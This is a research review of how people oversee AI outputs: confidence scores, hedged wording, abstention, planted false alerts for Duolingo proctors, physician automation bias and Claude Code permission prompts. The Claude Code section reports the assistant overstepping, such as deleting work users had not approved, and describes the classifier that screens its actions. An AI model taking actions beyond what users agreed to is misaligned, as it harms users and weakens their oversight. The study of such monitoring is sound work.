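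The most direct comparison of formats concerns human forecasters' confidence, not an AI's. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments with 923 people in total. Participants played electricity grid operators who had to decide whether to cut the power before high winds could start a fire. A chart showed the likely range of wind speeds. The forecasters' confidence appeared as words, as an icon below the chart, or as a change in the colour, transparency or blur of the range.

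Several of the icons and visual changes affected decisions about as much as words did, so a designer may have some freedom to choose whichever fits the screen. However, the best decision for earning the bonus depended only on the wind speeds in the chart, not on the forecasters' confidence. The experiments therefore show that people took the confidence information into account, but they don't show that it helped them decide better.

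Another choice is whether to show a score every time or flag only doubtful outputs. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues included a design that flagged uncertain suggestions, but the reported results combine it with a design that didn't flag them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested flags more directly. The researchers asked 210 people to read exchanges in which someone told an AI which puzzle piece to place, and to judge whether the AI had picked the right one.

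With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and expressed doubt about the moves they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. In a live system, however, nobody knows in advance which moves are wrong. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to decide where to add expressions of doubt, they could do more harm than good. That uncertainty predicted errors very poorly, as it was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55% of the time.

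Flagging only low-confidence predictions leaves the AI's confident errors unmarked, even when the confidence scores are well calibrated. Suppose a detector gives 200 alerts a confidence score of 70% and 800 alerts a score of 95%, and the screen flags only the first group. If the scores are calibrated, 60 of the flagged alerts and 40 of the unflagged ones are wrong. If proctors caught half of the errors in each group before the flag was added, and now catch 75% of the flagged errors but 25% of the unflagged ones, H rises only from 50% to 55%. A test of a confidence display should therefore include calibration cases where the AI is confidently wrong, and report H separately for them.

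### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither result differed significantly between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to confidence displays and more to how people and AI divide a task.

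That advice may go too far. The analysis compares experiments that showed confidence with others that didn't, and the two groups could also have differed in their tasks, participants and quality of scores, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of the same screen with and without a score. The results also varied widely between experiments, and an average across good and bad displays could hide the benefit of the good ones. But the finding is consistent with the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues, in which the score itself didn't significantly raise accuracy.

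The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

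Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, experiments on unfamiliar tasks, such as guessing strangers' incomes, may underestimate how much a confidence score would help an experienced proctor. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from the same 74 papers and emphasises helping people learn. For proctors, that could mean adding feedback on calibration cases to the confidence display after the A/B test ends.

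## Experiments that mark uncertainty in the output of language models

A prediction such as "copying" needs only one confidence score, and people tend to follow such scores without making better decisions. A language model may write a paragraph with several claims, some right and some wrong. Suppose the exam provider replaced its alerts with short written reports, such as "The candidate typed without corrections for 90 seconds, looked away from the screen twice, and then entered 40 words at an unusually steady speed." One score for the whole report wouldn't show a proctor which of these statements to check.

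A single score for the whole report would also be ambiguous. If each of the three statements has a 90% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73%. The interface could show either number as the report's "confidence". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage meant to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

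### How to score free text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Software usually records the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a certain token and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the log probabilities of the pieces of each word and convert the result into an uncertainty score:

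uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose a model builds the word "keystrokes" from three tokens with log probabilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9. The average is −0.4, and exp(−0.4) is 0.67, so the word's uncertainty is 33%. Adding the log probabilities instead would give 70%, and long words would look uncertain just because they have more tokens.

This score measures how predictable a word was, not whether the statement is true. A model that could equally well write "paused", "stopped" or "hesitated" gives each about a third of the probability. Whichever it picks then has an uncertainty of about 67%, although the choice hardly affects the meaning. A false statement can also consist entirely of predictable words, in which case its uncertainty scores are low.

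A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is in the whole answer or in each step of its reasoning. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't release token probabilities. However, models often state high confidence in wrong answers.

Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten reports conclude that the candidate copied, the score for copying is 70%. The software has to group the reports by meaning, so that "copied from a page" and "was transcribing a text" count as the same answer. Repeating the question takes more computing. The score also measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. Comparing answers or ratings from different models helps only if the models make different mistakes.

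Poelitz and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence on 554 moves in which a model placed a puzzle piece. The model was right 53% of the time. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, while the probabilities it stated when asked averaged 55%, close to its accuracy. But both methods were poor at separating right moves from wrong ones, scoring a right move above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. Rescaling the token probabilities lowered their average to 53% but didn't improve the separation.

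Similar-looking options are one cause of this poor separation. When the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model had often moved its confidence from the right piece to a single look-alike, whereas a useful score would have shown confidence split between the two.

### A traffic light for physicians

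*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial, which used ratings from several models. The researchers randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, to one of two versions of a screen. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

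The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, which was the same for every case. The other was a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% would average 80% and turn the light red.

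Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group then marked the answers. Under the marking scheme in Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration, physicians earned one point for each plausible diagnosis and one for each correct finding for or against it. The final diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate and 9 if it was reasonable, and suggested next steps earned up to 3. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

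This is good evidence that the two cues together helped these physicians on these cases. But everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one was responsible. This matters because only the traffic light could help physicians tell ChatGPT's right recommendations from its wrong ones. The benchmark accuracy is the same for every case, so it could only make them more or less wary of ChatGPT in general. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with neither cue, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, and both.

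The main result also averages over right and wrong recommendations. An average gain of 7.6 points could come from a gain of 15.2 points on the three cases with errors and no effect on the others, or from a gain of 20.2 points on the cases with errors and a loss of 5 on the rest. In a clinic where 10% of recommendations were wrong, the first pattern would raise scores by about 1.5 points, and the second would lower them by about 2.5. The plan included comparing the effect across the light's colours, which would be more informative than the overall average, particularly if the comparison also separated right recommendations from wrong ones.

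The errors may also have been easier for the light to flag than those in a clinic would be, because the researchers inserted them deliberately. The three rating models might miss more of the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, especially if they would make the same ones. One of the three was a version of the model that produced the recommendations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial from Qazi's group, tested how much harm such errors can do. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free advice, and the other half received advice with planted errors in three cases. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the errors, an adjusted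 difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the harm came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered the score on each by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Neither trial shows how much of that harm remained after physicians saw the cues. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, and the 2026 trial had no group with error-free advice. We therefore can't conclude that the cues in the 2026 trial would undo about half of the harm just because 7.6 is a little over half of 14.0.

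### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed the marking should be. They asked 192 people in the United States to answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model. Most participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. The model gave everyone the same answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

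One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

- **Whole answer:** a bar showed the model's stated uncertainty about its answer.
- **Steps:** a diagram connected the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty.
- **Words:** red shading marked uncertain words, using the formula above, and participants could set how uncertain a word had to be before it turned red.

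The table gives the estimated results.

| | No marking | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Marking words significantly increased overall agreement with the model, from 67% to 73%. Acceptance rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so people mainly became more willing to accept what they read. They were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones with marked words (a d′ of about 1.0) as without (0.9). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words reassure readers, who may see only a few red words and assume that the rest are sound.

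None of the formats significantly changed accuracy, but with 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. The results also depend on how often the model is wrong. If only 10% of its answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, marking words would have given the highest accuracy, about 84%, compared with 79% for no marking, but only because people agreed with the model more often when words were marked.

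With the step diagrams, people searched the web for 25% of the answers, compared with 34% with no marking, and followed fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Their concern is reasonable because the model itself supplied the steps and the uncertainties. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

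However, people with the diagrams still ran searches to check 34% of the wrong answers, about the same as the overall rate without marking, and only 16% of the right ones. The drop in searching was therefore mostly on answers that didn't need it. A good uncertainty display should have this effect, which would save time in a live review system. The diagrams did not help people catch more errors, perhaps because their searches often failed to settle the question.

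The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the groups also saw different kinds of display and scores produced by different methods. The scores for words came from token probabilities, while those for the other formats came from stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately varied the scoring method because developers use different methods for different levels of detail in practice. Shading words according to a better score might produce a different result.

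Experiments on highlighting in other settings have also had mixed results. Warren, Eser and colleagues describe one by Do and colleagues in which colour-coding parts of an answer by factuality made the answer easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. This could be the familiar pattern of people simply becoming more cautious.

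Highlighting has been more clearly useful in programming. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues marked the parts of AI-written code that a programmer was likely to edit. Programmers finished their tasks faster and preferred the marked version. Likely edits were a more relevant thing to mark than how predictable each token was. The equivalent for proctors would be marks on the kinds of statement they have often had to correct in past reports. Unlike many reviewers, though, programmers can run a doubtful line of code to see whether it works. Faster work also isn't proof of fewer errors, so a provider would still need to measure H and F.

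*U-Lens* (2026) starts from readers' doubts rather than the model's uncertainty. In its preliminary study, 12 people highlighted the passages in long AI answers that seemed uncertain to them, explained why, and described what they might do next. These doubts are a useful complement to word probabilities, because a reviewer may doubt a statement for reasons unrelated to how likely the model was to write it.

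### Hedged wording

A model can express doubt in the wording of its answer instead of adding marks. The best-known experiment on this is reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). According to Villavicencio and colleagues, answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. An impersonal version, roughly "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. So a small change in wording can alter the effect even when the stated level of doubt is about the same.

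Later experiments have tested related designs more often than they have repeated this one. Villavicencio and colleagues took their type of question and many of their measures from Kim's study, but marked uncertainty with a bar instead of a hedge. The bar did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers. The two results are compatible, since a bar is easier to ignore than the opening words of a sentence, and the models in the two studies may have expressed doubt about different answers.

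Poelitz and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether hedges need to be in the right places. When the AI gave a precise description of the puzzle piece it had chosen, people accepted 79% of right moves and 57% of wrong ones. Adding hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high lowered these figures to 60% and 50%. People became more cautious, but their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones (d′) fell from about 0.6 to 0.3. The fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

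The hedges were almost useless as warnings, since 29 of the 42 hedged moves were wrong (69%), compared with about 64% of all moves. Acceptance of right moves that received a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves that did not receive one rose from 56% to 62%, possibly because people took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the AI was sure. These last two comparisons cover few moves, but they illustrate how a bad signal can lead people both to reject right moves and to accept wrong ones. The experiment also showed that a fuller description can help without any expression of doubt. Compared with the AI's usual vague messages, describing the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right moves unchanged.

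Warren, Eser and colleagues tested labels, percentages and hedged wording on a much larger scale. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers carried a "high" or "low" confidence label or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others carried source icons, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". These additions slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of which additions they saw.

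The experiment measured opinions, not decisions to accept or reject an output, so it can't show whether the additions would reduce overreliance. It does suggest that labels matter most when people have no better evidence. A proctor rarely learns whether a candidate copied, so a misleading label could affect the proctor's judgment for a long time.

### Models that decline to answer

A system can also withhold its answer when it is too uncertain. The reviewer then judges the case alone, as in an answer-first design, but doesn't see an AI answer afterwards. This should prevent anchoring in these cases. In the student prediction task described earlier, when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people without AI help were right far more often than people who saw its answer, even when the answer came with a warning label.

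*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how withholding some answers affects people's response to the advice they do get. The researchers asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, people made a choice, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured acceptance of advice on the last two decisions, when both groups received it.

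| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between these two kinds of people. Acceptance rose among those who considered themselves skilled and fell among the others, though the fall was not significant on its own. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion, so they are more receptive when they have to do it less often. Less confident people may miss the help.

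The experiment could not measure overreliance because all of the advice was good. Each decision had two good options, and on the last two decisions the AI recommended the second one to anyone who had already picked the first. Someone who rejected the advice could still have made an equally good choice. Exploratory results suggest that withholding advice also helped the confident group make more accurate decisions. In a live system, however, some advice would be wrong, and more receptive reviewers could accept that too.

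The comparison group may also have exaggerated the effect. On the two decisions where one group saw "No advice available", the other group saw a recommendation for the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen well. Confident people may have become less receptive because the AI kept disagreeing with their good choices, not just because it gave them too much advice. The researchers withheld advice at random, so the experiment measures how people react to a system that sometimes declines to answer, not whether it declines at the right times.

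Withholding doubtful outputs also lowers the error rate among the remaining outputs. In the earlier example of 200 alerts with a calibrated score of 70% and 800 with a score of 95%, withholding the first group would reduce the share of wrong alerts from 10% to 5%. Since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, proctors might catch a smaller share of the remaining 40 wrong alerts. A provider testing such a system should measure H separately on those alerts, and accuracy on the 200 cases that proctors now judge alone.

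### Why some marks help more than others

Signal quality explains part of the difference between these experiments. The physicians' light combined ratings from three strong models and had to detect errors that researchers had planted. Villavicencio and colleagues used a smaller model's uncertainty about its own answers and deliberately left the model's overconfidence uncorrected, as many real products do. Within a single experiment, Poelitz and colleagues found that hedges in the right places helped far more than the same hedges placed nearly at random.

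A good signal helps only if the reviewer can act on it. A physician who sees a red light can draw on years of training to reconsider the symptoms and test results. The people who answered medical questions for Villavicencio and colleagues had no such training. One of them reported verifying the answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but was right only half of the time. Marking uncertainty would have prompted this person to check, which they were already doing. Easier questions or better sources might have been more useful.

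In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it had judged wrongly. People could either use the verdict or say that it needed more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two evidence documents on the same screen, which made checking much easier. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw why the AI was certain or uncertain.

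| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| People who opened every evidence document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, with a d′ of about 1.0. Explaining the uncertainty did not significantly reduce overreliance, and some people found those explanations contradictory or confusing. Both kinds of explanation led people to open less of the evidence, much as the step diagrams reduced web searches, but neither clearly changed how many wrong verdicts they used.

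The evidence seems to have mattered more than the certainty score. People said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the score in 31%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence one click away, on the same page, probably explains much of that difference. But every group had both the evidence and a certainty score, so the experiment can't show how much either one reduced overreliance. Choosing "do more research" was also easier than rejecting a verdict outright, since nobody had to do the research.

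Reviewers may have found the certainty score hard to interpret. The AI judged one claim false "with 31% certainty", which sounds as though the claim was probably true. The score came from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divides its probability between the options. If certainty is calculated as 1 minus the entropy in bits, for example, a verdict with an 82% probability has a certainty of only about 32%. A reviewer who read the score as the chance that the verdict was right would reject many good verdicts, so a provider should convert it into a calibrated probability before showing it.

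These results support linking each doubtful statement in the exam provider's reports to the moment in the recording that would confirm or refute it. A proctor could then check a statement such as "entered 40 words at an unusually steady speed" in a few seconds. The provider could test whether the marks add anything by randomly assigning proctors to one of four versions of the report: marks and links, marks only, links only, or neither. If links alone raised H as much as links and marks together, without a larger rise in F, the provider could leave out the uncertainty scores.

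## Tests and records from live review systems

People in a live review system judge real cases as part of their job, with habits built up over months. The records of such systems rarely include the right answers, but Duolingo got around this by hiding false alerts in its proctors' normal work.

### False alerts in exam reviews

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, report two studies at the Duolingo English Test. For each, they randomly chose 170 past exam sessions in which the detector had raised no copy-typing alert and proctors had found no misconduct. They left out sessions that had gone to a second level of review, so few of the 170 were likely to be borderline. They then attached a false alert to each session and mixed them into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors didn't know that any alerts were false. Their decisions couldn't affect the candidates,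 who already had their certificates.

The first study ran from 30 January to 13 February 2025. In its guidelines at the time, Duolingo told proctors to check the video for irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. Proctors rejected 50% of the false alerts. On 28 March, Duolingo took irregular typing off the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour. In the second study, from 15 to 31 July, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts (p = 0.001 for the difference).

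Taking irregular typing off the list may have mattered more than it seems, because the detector already looks for unusual typing. A proctor who cited it was largely repeating the alert. Under the new guidelines, proctors were to look for evidence that the detector didn't have.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison, not an A/B test. All the proctors used the old guidelines in winter and the new ones in summer, and the exam's visual design changed in between. Belzak and colleagues also used different sessions in the second study, so that proctors wouldn't recognise them. The detector's scores for the two sets were similar on average, but that doesn't show the videos were equally easy to judge. Duolingo could have avoided these problems by giving the new guidelines to a random half of its proctors and planting the same alerts for everyone in the same fortnight. Unlike many short tests,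 though, the second study began three and a half months after the change, so the novelty of the guidelines can't explain the result.

Duolingo also changed only the instructions and, as Lee points out, kept the model and the screen the same. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence about delays or confidence displays, but they suggest that an organisation should try clearer instructions before adding a 20-second wait to every case.

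### What happened to genuine alerts

Belzak and colleagues also looked at the alerts that the detector raised in ordinary work during the two periods, though nobody knew which of these alerts were right. Proctors rejected 9% of the alerts under the original guidelines and 13% under the revised ones (p = 0.003).

Proctors therefore rejected about 40 more of every 1,000 genuine alerts than before. Whether those extra rejections were mistakes depends on how many of the alerts were wrong. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that proctors caught wrong genuine alerts as often as they caught planted ones.

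| Share of genuine alerts that were wrong | Extra wrong alerts rejected, per 1,000 | Extra right alerts rejected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 |
| 10% | 21 | 19 |
| 18% | 38 | 2 |

The same records fit both a change that let 40 more cheats per 1,000 alerts go free and one that let almost none go free. Even if every genuine alert was right, proctors became somewhat better at telling planted alerts from genuine ones (d′ rose from 1.3 to about 1.7) and readier to reject alerts of both kinds (c fell from 0.67 to 0.29).

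But real false alarms are probably harder to catch than planted ones. The planted alerts were for candidates whose typing the detector had classed as normal, whereas real false alarms are for candidates whose typing looked like copying. Belzak and colleagues estimate that the detector flags about 1% of honest candidates, which could still make many alerts wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidates copy and the detector catches them all. It would also flag 98 of the 9,800 honest candidates, so about a third of its alerts would be wrong. In this example, proctors who rejected 9% of alerts would have caught at most 27% of those errors, compared with the 50% they caught in the first study.

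One proctor's mistake doesn't necessarily affect the candidate. According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), at least two proctors independently review each session, difficult sessions go to a senior proctor or manager, and candidates can appeal some results. If two proctors each had a 50% chance of upholding a false alert, and their mistakes were independent, both would uphold it 25% of the time. But two people who see the same alert beside the same video are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so both would probably uphold it more often than that.

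### Differences by nationality

The overall rates hid large differences between candidates. The table shows how often proctors rejected false alerts against the three largest groups.

| Candidates | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines | Sessions in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western (American, Canadian, French) | 68% | 87% | 25 and 30 |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% | 28 and 17 |
| Indian | 40% | 58% | 15 and 19 |

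Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the false alerts against Chinese candidates and 32% of those against Western ones. This gap shrank from 50 percentage points to 16 under the revised guidelines and was no longer statistically significant. The gap between Western and Indian candidates stayed at just under 30 points. It was significant in the second study (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.088).

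Only the improvement for Chinese candidates was statistically significant on its own. Belzak and colleagues write in their discussion that the rise for Western candidates was also significant, but they report a p-value of 0.104 for it in their results. Each group had only 15 to 30 sessions, so a few unusual recordings could change any of these percentages a lot.

The difference may come partly from the proctors' nationalities, 46% of which are from the Americas and 24% from Europe. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), an earlier study at the same company, found signs that proctors were less likely to find violations by candidates of similar nationality to their own than by others. It also found tentative evidence that decisions based on AI signals were less prone to this bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone. However,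 the false alerts suggest that AI signals are a weak safeguard, because a proctor who is more suspicious of some candidates may be more likely to believe an alert against them.

### High scores on routine checks

Lee reports that Duolingo's proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's "accuracy calibration metrics", yet they accepted half of the false alerts in the first study. Duolingo's manual describes a calibration tool that shows many proctors the same sessions and tells each one how the majority decided. If the scores above 90% come from this tool, they measure agreement with colleagues, so proctors who all accepted the same false alert would all get full marks.

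A score based on verified answers could also hide the problem. Suppose 5% of test sessions carry a false alert, and a proctor accepts half of those alerts but judges everything else correctly. The proctor's overall score is 97.5%, while a separate score for wrong outputs (H) would be 50%.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, can run commands and change files on the user's computer. In manual mode, it prompts the user to approve or reject each of these actions before taking it. A long task can produce dozens of prompts.

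Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code outlines before starting a task.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone can't prove it, just as it can't for the police officers who followed VioGén in 95% of cases. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% doesn't prove that users became more careless either, since a better model would propose fewer commands worth rejecting. The rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted.

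Anthropic ran a test in which the correct decision was known in advance. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the environment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

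These figures measure H, which the approval rate can't measure. If the testers rejected safe commands about as often as ordinary users reject all commands (3%), their d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts. On that assumption, they lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, rather than just becoming more accepting. But the 3% comes from different people doing different work, and the testers may also have rejected fewer safe commands by the end.

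The decline looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. But Anthropic doesn't state whether the researchers randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If they didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the hastiest from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands a programmer would catch on a company's live database, but it shows that a prompt can fail badly even when its text makes the danger plain.

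The test compared testers' decisions with those of "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether to block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. The test didn't compare two versions of the prompt, so it can't show whether a delay or a risk score would have helped.

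People could help more with actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them. In its earlier post, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asked Claude Code to "clean up" some work knows whether that included deleting the shared copy. Such complementary knowledge makes human review worthwhile, if the user reads the approval prompt.

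Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it published them to justify making auto mode the default. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and in October it said it planned to extend the feature to most of its other apps. The company describes the test in enough detail to make the main result credible, but outsiders would need to see the dangerous commands to judge how obvious they were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

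Its other comparison is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Ways around a tedious prompt

Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch off the review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of people using Codex, its programming assistant, inside the company allowed every command that began with "python". Those commands can also do almost anything.

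An approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see, and it leaves out other forms of supervision. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, an article from Digital Watch, describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the software more often when something looked wrong. An experienced user who watches the work and stops it twice may be a better reviewer than a new user who clicks "approve" 80 times, but the approval rate would reflect only the new user's activity.

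If an organisation adds a minimum dwell time, some reviewers will probably look for a way around it too. Proctors can't usually turn off the review screen, but they could open several cases in different tabs and let the timers run at the same time.

### A drug alert that clinicians couldn't ignore

A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested an alert that was a much stronger obstacle than a wait. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered either warfarin, which prevents blood clots, or the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who was already on the other. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The alert used a fixed rule, not an AI prediction.

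Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one group, an alert blocked orders for a risky drug combination that included an antibiotic. Clinicians who still wanted the combination had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was the usual practice.

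With the block, clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 alerts, meaning they did not place it again within ten minutes. In the other group, they dropped 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. The block cut the share of orders that clinicians placed again by about half, from 86.5% to 43%. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe clinicians with the block as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the fall in the adjusted odds of reordering.

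The trial counted every dropped order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. Each month, the researchers checked for patients whose necessary treatment the block had delayed or prevented, and after about six months they had found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The hospitals' ethics board ended the trial early. It had initially hesitated to approve the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half of the clinicians might be unethical.

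Accounts differ on whether the patients came to harm. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said that none did, and the researchers found no record of an infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. But *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, an article in Fierce Healthcare, quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". Four delays are a lot, given that the alerts concerned only 52 patients. The trial did not establish how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so nobody can say whether it did more good than harm.

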